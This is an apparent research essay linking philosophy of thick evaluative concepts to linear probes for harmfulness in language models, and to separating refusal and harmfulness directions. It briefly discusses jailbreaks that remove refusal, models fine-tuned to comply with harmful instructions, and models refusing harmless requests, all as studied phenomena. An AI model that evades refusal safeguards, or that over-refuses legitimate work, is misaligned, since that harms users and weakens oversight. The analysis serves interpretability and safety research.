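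His evidence includes the behaviour of people who find the word objectionable. They avoid saying not only "Isolde is chaste" but also "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan", none of which implies that she is. Ordinary parts of a word's meaning don't carry over into such sentences. Someone who asks whether Tom is a bachelor, for example, hasn't implied that he is unmarried. In another example, from Matti Eklund, a man complains that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes that next year's will be lewd. If "lewd" meant partly "bad", the remark should sound confused, but to many people it doesn't.

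Kyle tries to explain why objectors avoid the word while keeping the idea that "chaste" partly means "good". "She isn't happy" usually suggests that she is unhappy, and "she isn't chaste" may also suggest that she is unchaste, a criticism that objectors don't want to make. The question and the conditional both treat it as possible that Isolde is chaste. If "chaste" partly means "good for showing restraint", people who think restraint is never good in itself will think nobody is chaste, so they have no reason to use either sentence. Väyrynen's explanation is simpler because it relies on a single mechanism, and Kyle's doesn't help much with the carnival example.

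If the pragmatic view is right, inseparability is false, because the evaluation isn't part of the concept. The view bears less directly on the outsider claim. If the rest of the meaning of "chaste" is neutral, an outsider could learn exactly whom the word applies to and would miss only why people use it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a pragmatic view can leave embedded evaluations in the meaning. "Courageous" might not mean "good" but still require speakers to judge which goals are worth a risk.

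### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Linguists test whether a speaker merely suggests something by checking whether the speaker can take it back without self-contradiction. "There is the door, but I'm not saying you should leave" is odd but consistent, whereas "Tom is a bachelor, but I'm not saying he is unmarried" is contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, applied this test to twelve thick words, six positive and six negative. They recruited 868 native English speakers, excluded 89 who failed a training round on what "contradict" means, and divided the other 779 into seven groups.

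Some groups of participants read sentences in which a speaker described Amy or her behaviour as rude, friendly, cruel and so on, then denied saying anything negative or positive. The comparison groups read about a speaker who called something a couch but denied saying it was furniture, or who said that Zoe ate some of the cookies but denied saying she left any. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

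| What the speaker took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of an ordinary word's meaning (couch, furniture) | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick word, about character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick word, about character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that a phrase carries in most contexts (some, not all) | 3.04 |
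| A suggestion that depends on the occasion | 2.70 |

Thick words as a whole scored slightly but significantly below ordinary word meanings, and far above mere suggestions. Scores for individual words varied widely, and when the words were applied to behaviour, "cruel" averaged 8.05 and "honest" 5.12. The comparison sentences varied too. One about a lake, meant to illustrate a plain contradiction, averaged 6.10, which was lower than nine of the twelve thick words when applied to behaviour.

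These results count against the view that thick words convey evaluation in the way that "some" conveys "not all", but they count less against pragmatic views in general. Many philosophers distinguish what a sentence presupposes from what it asserts, yet speakers can't comfortably take back a presupposition either. For example, "Tom has stopped smoking" presupposes that Tom used to smoke, and someone who says it can't comfortably go on to deny that he did. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020), an earlier version of the study, described Väyrynen as holding that thick words presuppose their evaluations. In 2021, Willemsen and Reuter described him as holding that the words merely suggest them in most contexts. The test is evidence against the second view but not the first.

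No existing account of thick concepts had predicted the gap between positive and negative words. Willemsen and Reuter found it in the 2020 experiment, with 205 participants, and predicted before the 2021 one that it would appear again. A follow-up with 399 people ruled out the explanation that the negative words were more extreme and so harder to neutralise, because participants rated the positive words as more extreme. Perhaps people can more easily imagine somebody being too honest than being cruel in a good way. But the gap also appeared when the words described character, and it is harder to see how an honest character could be bad. Alternatively, listeners may be stricter with a speaker who insults someone and then backs away from the insult. If so, some of the high ratings for "cruel" and "rude" measure disapproval of the speaker instead of contradiction.

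Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same gap between "good" and "bad". That makes the results harder to interpret. Hardly anyone doubts that positive evaluation is part of what "good" means, so a lower rating for "good" can't show that its evaluation is merely suggested.

In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) then asked 700 people about speakers who said they meant a word in a fully neutral way. Negative thick words again scored well above the midpoint of the scale. Positive ones averaged 4.90, but most answers fell at the extremes, with 1 and 9 the most common. Positive thin words such as "good" showed a similar split around an average of 5.57. Willemsen and colleagues think that people can call behaviour honest or good just to say that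 it met ordinary expectations, without praising anyone. "Cruel" has no such use, because nobody expects a minimum of cruelty. If they are right, the test partly measures whether the speaker is praising someone, rather than whether "honest" means something positive.

The gap between positive and negative thick words may not be robust. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) combines the cancellation test with measures of word association and sentence completion in English, Dutch and Italian, and reports no reliable difference between positive and negative words. It also reports that thick words behave differently from descriptive words that people rate as equally pleasant or unpleasant, so valence alone doesn't explain what is distinctive about thick words.

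### Evaluative all the way through

Defenders of inseparability could welcome high contradiction ratings, since they too think that thick words are evaluative in meaning. Willemsen and Reuter note that low ratings would have refuted inseparability. But the ratings for negative words are harder to reconcile with the two most developed recent versions of the view, from Roberts and Simon Kirchin.

Roberts uses tact to explain what an irreducibly thick concept would be. We can say roughly what tact involves, such as concern for other people's feelings, but the features that make acts tactful follow no neutral pattern. Leaving a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting people is usually impolite but may be tactful if they are about to embarrass themselves. Only a judgement about the particular case settles which features matter, and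 this commits Roberts to a strong form of holism about reasons.

A defender of separability could agree with this much, for the reason Roberts gives against relying on shapelessness. Roberts therefore adds that these features make the act tactful, which is different from making it good. Calling an act tactful evaluates it without calling it good, and someone can recognise that an act was tactful while leaving open whether it was good, bad or neither. This distinguishes the position from all the analyses above, but it also raises the question of why "tactful" counts as evaluative at all. Roberts suggests that people can disagree about evaluative concepts in a way that no decree could settle. Customs officials can rule that a tomato counts as a vegetable and end the dispute for their purposes, but a ruling on whether a remark was tactful would not resolve the original disagreement.

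Jonathan Dancy suggests instead that we need some further fact, such as thirst, to explain why water matters to what someone should do, but no further fact to explain why courage does (discussed by Väyrynen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers who think all reasons depend on a person's motives will reject this, because on their view courage matters to what someone should do only if that person cares about it or about something it helps achieve.

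Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, objects even to the common statement that thick concepts unite evaluation and description, because it implies that the two are separate ingredients. On his view, "wicked" is exactly as evaluative as "bad", only more specific. Colour may be a helpful comparison, since "red" is more specific than "coloured" but nobody analyses it as "coloured" plus an ingredient unrelated to colour. Kirchin also rejects the assumption that every use of an evaluative concept must be for or against something. He counts "macabre" and "grotesque" as evaluative even when a critic uses them without approval or disapproval, and suggests that "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative too.

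If even judgements of similarity are evaluative, almost no description is neutral, and it becomes much easier for a concept to count as shapeless. We would then learn less about cruelty in particular from finding that it is shapeless.

Roberts and Kirchin both allow the valence of a thick concept to vary with context, which Kirchin calls evaluative flexibility. This fits "honest" and "tactful" well enough, and it would roughly explain the divided answers about positive words. "Cruel" is harder to explain this way, because participants found it about as contradictory to call behaviour cruel and deny saying anything negative as to take back part of the meaning of "couch" or "widow". Roberts and Kirchin could attribute this to people's strictness about insults, or say that cruelty is nearly always bad without "bad" being part of the concept. But the simpler explanation seems to be that "cruel"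 means something negative.

### What is left of the argument

The disentangling argument seriously weakens one view, that the meaning of every evaluative word contains a neutral description that determines what the word applies to. Even against this view, the argument depends on the outsider claim, which is most plausible in Williams's version. People who want to predict how a community will use "chaste" need to understand why it values chastity, but they needn't value it themselves. The strongest form of the claim, that no amount of neutral observation could ever be enough, is only as well supported as shapelessness.

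Whether thick concepts are shapeless remains an open question, and the answer may differ from one concept to another. "Rude" may have a neutral equivalent even if "tactful" doesn't, so proving that one concept is shapeless would not settle whether the others are. Roberts says that a defender of irreducible thickness needs only some thick concepts to be shapeless.

Inseparability has the weakest support. The argument doesn't establish it, since Elstein and Hurka's analysis is consistent with the argument's conclusion, and shapelessness wouldn't establish it either. The cancellation experiments can't decide the question, because people who think "cruel" contains "bad" as a separable part and people who think its evaluation can't be separated from its description can both predict high ratings.

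Elstein and Hurka's approach seems to fit harm most naturally. The formal definitions from 2022 have a neutral structure, but choosing a default and assigning utilities often require value judgements, which are embedded evaluations in Väyrynen's sense. An outsider who knew only the structure could not tell whether the diner who left no tip had harmed the waiter. Once told which defaults and utilities a community uses, the outsider could work out the answer without sharing the community's values.

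## What the argument implies for a linear probe

A direction in a model's activations may separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if harmful requests share no pattern that anyone can state in neutral terms. This shapelessness concerns neutral descriptions of requests and their effects, whereas a probe is a linear function of the model's activations. Those activations are a highly non-linear function of the text, and the layers that produce them may already have combined the features that bear on harm.

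Even a probe that sorted every possible request correctly would leave the philosophical dispute over shapelessness open. The model's weights and the probe's weights would together amount to a very long description of the harmful requests that contains no evaluative words. A defender of shapelessness could reply that billions of numbers don't describe a real similarity that anyone could understand independently of the concept of harmfulness. They could add that the model learned from text by people who often use words like "cruel".

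Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that new cases are hard to predict from old ones for non-evaluative concepts too. Nobody has managed to say what "red" or "horse" applies to without using the word or something close to it, and the same may be true of "painful". Few people would conclude from this that a probe can't detect whether a text is about horses.

### Harm that depends on a combination

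A concept can have no direction in one set of numbers and an obvious one in the next, as in this small example. A doctor either gives a patient a drug (x₁ = +1) or withholds it (x₁ = −1), and the patient either is allergic to the drug (x₂ = +1) or needs it (x₂ = −1). Harm occurs when x₁ and x₂ match, because the doctor either gave the drug to an allergic patient or withheld it from one who needs it.

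Suppose a linear rule predicts harm when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and no harm otherwise. To get the two harmful cases right, it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
−w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0, so b is positive. To get the two harmless cases right, it needs

w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0
−w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding these gives 2b ≤ 0, so b is not positive. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

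If the four cases are equally common, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. This is because reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ swaps the two harmful cases with each other and does the same to the two harmless cases. The difference-of-means method produces no direction, because both classes average (0, 0).

Now add a layer with two units. Each applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

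h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given, patient allergic | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Drug withheld, patient needs it | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Drug given, patient needs it | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug withheld, patient allergic | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe on h₁ and h₂ with equal weights and a threshold of 1 classifies every case correctly. The difference-of-means method finds the same direction, since the harmful cases now average (1, 1) and the harmless cases average (0, 0).

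Giving the drug counts towards harm with one patient and against it with another, as holism about reasons allows. Holism is therefore compatible with a single harmfulness direction, as long as an earlier layer has combined the relevant features. Critics of particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles, make a similar point in reply to arguments from holism. They argue that the ways in which reasons change with context might themselves follow rules (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). In the drug example, the rule is simply that harm occurs when x₁ = x₂.

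The same construction works when there is no short rule. Given k features, each +1 or −1, we can label each combination harmful or harmless arbitrarily. For each harmful combination s, we add a unit that computes ReLU(s·x − k + 1). If x = s, then s·x = k and the unit outputs 1. Otherwise, s·x is at most k − 2 and the unit outputs 0. The sum of these units is 1 for every harmful combination and 0 for every harmless one, so this layer has a direction for the concept even if the labels follow no pattern.

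The number of units a network needs to store a patternless concept of harm would grow with the number of possible combinations of features. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to illustrate how quickly combinations multiply. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be disgusting together, so a diner who wants the best salad has to consider combinations. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years. The network would also learn nothing about one combination from seeing the others. Shapelessness could therefore stop a probe from generalising to new cases, but it can't rule out a direction that fits the cases already labelled.

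### Why separating 450 prompts shows little

A linear probe can easily fit the labelled cases in a space with thousands of dimensions. A result usually credited to Thomas Cover shows that a linear rule can separate n points in d dimensions under any labelling if the points are in general position and n is at most d + 1. General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

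A linear rule has d weights and a constant, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. If we label each point +1 or −1 and require w·x + b to equal the label, we get one equation per point. For d + 1 or fewer points in general position, these equations always have a solution, so a linear rule can fit any labeling of the points.

XSTest has 450 prompts, and an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. If the 450 activations are in general position, a researcher could label each prompt "harmful" or "harmless" by coin toss and still find a direction that separates the two groups perfectly. Linear rules can produce every labelling of such points up to a limit of 4,097 points, and Cover's formula implies that they can still produce half of all possible labellings of 8,194. In two dimensions, the limit is three points. The drug example has four cases, but a straight line can still produce 14 of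 their 16 possible labellings, all except the harm labelling and its reverse.

In practice, activations cluster, so fitting arbitrary labels may take very large weights, which many training methods penalise. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would have an AUC of about 0.5 on new prompts. Schwarz tested directions on prompts that weren't used to compute them, so Cover's result can't explain the near-perfect scores, although surface cues might. But because of Cover's result, perfect separation of the training prompts is almost no evidence that a model represents harm.

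### The argument that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could not learn moral concepts if the concepts had no pattern. They were arguing against particularists, who hold that there is "no codifiable pattern" connecting descriptions to moral verdicts (quoted by Dabbagh (2006), in *Moral Reasons*). They begin with the example of a broken promise. At first we think breaking it was wrong. Then we learn that keeping it would have led to someone's death, and we decide that breaking it was right. Later we learn that many more people died because it was broken, and we return to our first verdict. Each change in verdict follows new descriptive information.

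The argument relies partly on supervenience, the claim that situations can't differ in value without differing in some other way. Given that claim, some generalisation about harm would have to be true. If we described every possible situation in which somebody comes to harm, in complete neutral detail, and joined the descriptions with "or", any situation that fit one of them would be harmful.

Both sides agree that this list isn't a moral principle. Most of its detail is irrelevant, and it explains nothing. Roberts points out that supervenience means only that evaluative and non-evaluative features vary together, not that one depends on the other. The particularist Jonathan Dancy, whom Dabbagh quotes, calls supervenience "too indiscriminate" to pick out the features that make a particular act wrong. Supervenience guarantees the equivalent of the network with one unit for each harmful combination,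 but it doesn't guarantee anything simpler.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore add a premise about learning, which Tsu reconstructs in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012). People learn "right" or "game" from a limited number of examples and then apply the word correctly to cases they have never met. On this view, the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that learners have picked up. The pattern may be very complex, and may be a list of alternatives. If some games have feature F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, all of them have the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". The sum h₁ + h₂ in the drug example has this form, since it is above zero if the doctor has made one mistake or the other.

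In one of several replies that Tsu collects, Jay Garfield objects that people can only learn a pattern if it is short and clear, and nobody has produced such an account of what all games share. This is a weak objection to probes. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a paper by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are restricted, and a network can follow a standard far too long to survey. Väyrynen notes that a pattern too complicated for people to express would still be a pattern, so shapelessness would be false.

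Dancy replies by appealing to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People are quicker to recognise that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. If moral concepts work like this, people could learn them even if the cases they cover have no feature in common.

This reply suits a linear probe surprisingly well. Take the mean activation of the harmful examples as the prototype of harm and the mean of the harmless ones as the other prototype, and ask which of the two a new activation x is closer to. Subtracting the squared distances gives

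‖x − μ_safe‖² − ‖x − μ_harm‖² = 2(μ_harm − μ_safe)·x + ‖μ_safe‖² − ‖μ_harm‖²

If the harmful and harmless prototypes are the mean activations of their classes, the difference between the squared distances from an activation x to each prototype is linear in x, because the squared length of x cancels. The direction of this linear function is the difference of means, and the function changes sign halfway between them. Choosing the nearer prototype is therefore the same as using a difference-of-means probe with its threshold at the midpoint. A linear probe can thus carry out the method described by a particularist who explains moral learning by prototypes, provided that the model's activations place similar cases close together.

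Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that being closer to one prototype than to the other is itself a pattern. Whether that pattern is neutral depends on how we measure closeness. Tsu makes this point with jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure. They are similar by some measures and dissimilar by others, so the claim that a word must apply to similar things is empty until someone specifies a measure. In a language model, the distances between activations result from training on text full of evaluations.

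Tsu, drawing on McDowell, replies that people can apply a moral concept because they share a form of life with its other users. When an adult puts on a colourful costume and dances for elderly parents, a Chinese observer may see filial piety, while a foreigner has no idea why. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of what insiders wrote about piety, so it isn't in the foreigner's position. The foreigner's confusion therefore gives no reason to expect the model's activations to lack the distinction between acts that show filial piety and acts that don't.

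Some particularists make a stronger claim, that no finite formula can take all the reasons in a case and return the right verdict. Selim Berker, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this leaves them without a coherent idea of what it means for something to count in favour of an act. If the particularists are right anyway, every trained network must get some cases wrong, because a network is a finite formula, and replacing a linear probe with a more complicated classifier would not prevent this. Human brains are finite too, so people would presumably also get some cases wrong. Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept this, and think that even a wise person's moral skill can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

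Supervenience imposes one limit on probes. An evaluation may depend on anything in the situation, but a probe's score depends only on what the model has read. If a nurse and a poisoner send the same question about a lethal dose with no earlier context, the activations are identical, so no direction can separate the two requests, whichever theory of evaluation is correct.

### A neural network trained on moral cases

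Dancy suggested in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) and later work that neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini examined this in 2013 by training a small network on moral cases. Each case described Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, and included a motive or a consequence. The network read each case one phrase at a time and had 24 hidden units, whose values correspond to an activation. Guarini trained it on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 more.

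Guarini then looked for the direction along which the hidden values varied most across all 326 cases. Permissible cases lay towards one end and impermissible cases towards the other, although the network had received no information about which cases were similar. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved a case towards the permissible end.

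The network classified every case of killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible. Guarini's tests suggest that the killing and the escape each had an effect of its own, contrary to a strong holist view that they work only as an indivisible whole. The network classified the killing alone as impermissible, but when he kept the escape and replaced "kills" with an input new to the network, the classification changed to "permissible". By a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each group, one of the killings to escape a burden was also closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones. Guarini concludes that each feature always pushes in the same direction, but by a varying amount.

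The closeness result shows that a case may lie on the impermissible side of the network's final boundary and still resemble the permissible cases in most other respects, a resemblance that a single score can leave out.

Guarini adds a general argument against extreme holism. If features had no tendencies outside the cases in which they occur, a learner would have to store every case separately and have no basis for judging a new one. If cases were indivisible, they might all be equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Points arranged like this are in general position, so a linear rule can split them under any labelling, but their positions would not help classify a new case. Dancy avoids this objection by allowing features a default tendency that context can reverse.

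The experiment is weak evidence about morality itself. Guarini chose the labels, and a network trained on labels that follow a pattern can be expected to reflect that pattern. The inputs weren't neutral either, since deciding that someone is "innocent" or that a burden has been "imposed" already takes some moral judgement. Each feature also always pushed the output in the same direction, unlike giving the drug in the example above. But the experiment does undermine the suggestion that a network's success would favour the more extreme kinds of particularism, because principles about separate features describe well how this network succeeded.

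### What a direction says about separability

Finding a harmfulness direction would not show that harmfulness has separable parts. The sum h₁ + h₂ separates harmful from harmless treatment perfectly, but each unit detects one kind of mistake, and neither stands for a neutral description or for disapproval. A model could also have a direction for tact, even if Roberts is right that tact is unanalysable.

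Separability doesn't require a single direction either. Hare could analyse harm in the drug example as "the treatment doesn't suit the patient, and I disapprove of it for that reason". An outsider could learn the first part, which is neutral, yet the layer that contains only x₁ and x₂ has no direction for harm.

More specific models of how activations might represent harm do make different predictions. Let c_k be the part of the activation that represents a request's topic k, such as poison or fraud, and let y be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out noise, three possibilities are

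- **Additive:** x = c_k + y·v, where v is a general valence vector that the model also uses for "cruel", "stingy" and "bad".
- **Interaction:** x = c_k + y·v_k, where the vector that marks harm depends on the topic.
- **Unanalysable harm feature:** x = c_k + y·g, where g marks harm on every topic but isn't built from a general valence vector.

In the additive model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones on the same topic by v, whatever the topic. A direction learned from matched requests about poison will therefore rank harmful requests about fraud above harmless ones. But a threshold set on one topic may not work on another. If poison as a topic adds 3 to the score, baking adds 0 and harmfulness adds 2, a pharmacology student's question about poisons scores 3 and a request for help hiding peanuts in an allergic guest's biscuits scores 2. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless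 ones on the same topic, but any threshold low enough to flag the peanut request also flags the student's question. Schwarz's old thresholds, which flagged most legitimate requests on dangerous topics, may have failed partly for this reason.

In the interaction model, transfer from topic j to topic k depends on the angle between v_j and v_k. Transfer works if the vectors point in similar directions, fails if they are perpendicular, and reverses the ranking if they point in opposite directions. Training on many topics can hide a failure to transfer. Suppose there are 16 kinds of harm whose vectors have the same length and are all perpendicular to one another. A probe along their average still separates harmful from harmless for every kind, though the gap is only a quarter (1/√16) of what the best direction for that kind would give. If the noise is small, this probe will appear to capture what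 all harms share. But on a seventeenth kind, perpendicular to the rest, it will do no better than guessing. Researchers can detect this failure only by testing on kinds of harm left out of training entirely.

A word-only baseline, a classifier that gives each word one weight and ignores word order and context, tests whether individual words are enough to identify harm. If they are, it can do nearly as well as a probe, but if harm depends on combinations of words, it can fail completely, as a linear rule on x₁ and x₂ does.

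| Model | Transfer to a new kind of harm | Word-only baseline | Valence direction learned from other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Ranking transfers within each topic; threshold may not | Close to the probe if single words carry valence | Separates harmful from harmless |
| Interaction | Good between similar kinds, poor between others | Fails where the combination decides | Works for some kinds of harm only |
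| Unanalysable harm feature | Ranking transfers within each topic; threshold may not | Worse than the probe on unfamiliar cases | Adds little |

Transfer can't distinguish the additive model from an unanalysable harm feature, because their equations have the same form. They differ only in the last column, which researchers can also test by ablation. Removing v should eliminate the difference between harmful and harmless requests if the additive model is right, but leave it mostly intact if the language model relies on a separate g. A partial overlap between g and v would be hard to interpret. Harmful things are usually bad, so g would probably have some component along v for purely statistical reasons. Kirchin, who thinks "wicked" is only more specific than "bad", could also expect the two to overlap without thinking that either is an ingredient of the other.

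None of the three models fully translates a philosophical view. The additive model looks most like Hare's view, but it omits the "because" that, as Roberts explains, a two-part analysis needs to connect the evaluation to the neutral features. For example, a remark might spare someone's feelings but be good only because it delayed a listener who would otherwise have stepped in front of a bus. Adding a vector for "spares feelings" to a vector for "good" gives the same result for this remark as for a tactful one that is good because it spares feelings. A model would need some interaction between content and valence to represent the "because", so evidence for the interaction model would not be evidence that evaluation and description are inseparable.

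## Refusal and harmfulness as two directions

Researchers have often scored requests for harmfulness with a direction found in a study of refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediated refusal in 13 open chat models, meaning that intervening on it changed whether a model refused. This meets the strictest sense of "capture", which requires that the model use the direction, but only for refusal. It doesn't show that the models use the same direction to judge harm.

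The refusal and harmfulness directions are easy to confuse because Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which describes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse), still treats the two as one, projecting activations onto the refusal direction and calling the result a harmfulness score. The defence acts only when this score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, so it should not affect about 97.5% of them.

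Ordinary training data can't settle which reading is right. Suppose that a request's activation is

x = c + y·h + r·f

where c is common to all requests, y is 1 if the request is harmful and r is 1 if the model is going to refuse it. The vectors h and f mark harmfulness and refusal. If the model refuses all the harmful requests and no others, y equals r every time, and the difference of means is h + f. The same direction would result if the model marked only harmfulness, only refusal, or both.

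### Requests that the model gets wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using requests that chat models handle wrongly. They sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. They then checked which cluster each of the other two groups was closer to.

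Zhao and colleagues did this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with template tokens that a chat format adds to mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because they had noticed that refusals depended heavily on the template tokens. The activations at both positions can depend on the whole instruction.

| Group | At the instruction's last token | After the template tokens |
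|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations therefore clustered by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The instruction's last token was the only position where both mistaken groups clustered by harmfulness in every model.

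In the formula above, a harmful request that the model answers has, on average, the activation c + h. Its distance from refused harmful requests (c + h + f) is the length of f, and its distance from answered harmless ones (c) is the length of h. The clustering test therefore shows only which of the two vectors is longer at each position. A weaker refusal signal could already be present at the instruction's last token, and a weaker harm signal could remain after the template.

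Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful request might end up near the harmless ones after the template because the model has misclassified it as harmless by then. The second position would then also encode harmfulness, with some errors, and clustering alone can't rule this out.

### Steering with each direction

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the instruction's last token. The refusal direction is the same difference taken after the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 would mean perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so this overlap is small but probably not accidental.

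*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a similar figure, 0.16, for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. The harmfulness direction came from harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and the average scores of the two classes were about five standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this gap corresponds to an AUC above 0.999.

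Two directions can have low cosine similarity without having independent effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, and that orthogonal directions can still interact when researchers intervene on them. Later layers are non-linear, so adding one direction at an early layer can change the activations' projection onto the other at a later layer. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues could make Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests by adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction.

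We would expect that if a harm signal feeds into the decision to refuse, but also if both directions simply promote refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task, in which the two explanations predict opposite answers. The prompt states what the user wants and asks whether this could cause harm, and the model is to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A refusal normally begins with something negative, but here a model that detects harm should begin with an affirmative word.

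Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction led the model to refuse ordinary harmless requests, but also to answer "Certainly" about the cake, so the direction can't just be a push towards refusing or towards affirmative words. The simplest explanation is that it changes something that both the refusal and the answer about harm depend on.

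### Is "No" a refusal?

On LessWrong, a commenter called jamies questioned what the test shows about the refusal direction. A model that says "No" to a question has answered it rather than refused to answer. If steering with the refusal direction mostly produced "No", the direction had failed to produce a real refusal on this task, which might count against the claim that it mediates refusal at all. The commenter thought the main result about the harmfulness direction still held.

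Zhao replied that the "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers, because the prompt allows only "Certainly" or "No". He considers "refusal direction" a functional name. In his view, models may learn during fine-tuning to refuse with certain words, and the direction mostly promotes those words or others with a similar meaning in context. When jamies asked what would happen without the two-answer restriction, Zhao expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

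The reply is reasonable, but it weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" about the cake that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. But if the direction promotes the word "No" whatever the question, the model would give the same answer even if its judgement had changed. The bomb example suggests that the direction does promote the word. Adding it turned "Certainly" into "No", and it would be odd to conclude that the model now judged bomb-making harmless. A version of the question in which "No" meant "yes, this could cause harm", or in which the two answers were arbitrary letters, would separate an effect on the judgement from an effect on the word.

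The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal, but much weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no effect on judgements of harm.

Refusal may not be a single direction either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities, and vague requests. The directions differed, with those for safety and content policy closer to each other than to the rest, but steering with any of them had much the same effect. Some refusals have nothing to do with harm, as when a model declines to book a flight because it has no access to a booking system, which is another reason not to read a refusal score as a harm score.

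### Harm scores when refusal fails

Jailbreaks also help separate the two signals, since a successful one removes the refusal but leaves the request harmful. Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts by how close their activations were to each cluster. Refusal scores were low overall, but harmfulness scores stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. They call these scores the model's "beliefs", though the scores only measure which cluster an activation is closer to.

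Latent Guard is a detector built on the harmfulness score. On prompts that wrapped a harmful request in persuasive language and had succeeded against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, was right only 17.8% of the time. All of these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The comparison is informative only because Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The persuasion prompts were Latent Guard's most favourable case, and the two detectors were closer on other jailbreaks.

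Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed but their harmfulness scores hardly did. This supports a distinction between registering harm and refusing. But Zhao and colleagues add on their project page that the training had little effect on the refusal scores either. If so, the refusal scores no longer matched what the models did, so they can't simply be a record of the decision to refuse.

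### The instruction's last token

The harmfulness direction is taken from activations at the end of the instruction, where the last token differs between requests. One request may end in a full stop, another in a question mark and a third in the word "bomb". Because each layer adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it, the activation can carry a trace of that token through many layers. The refusal direction avoids this problem because it is taken after the template, where every request has the same last token, so differences between activations must come from earlier tokens.

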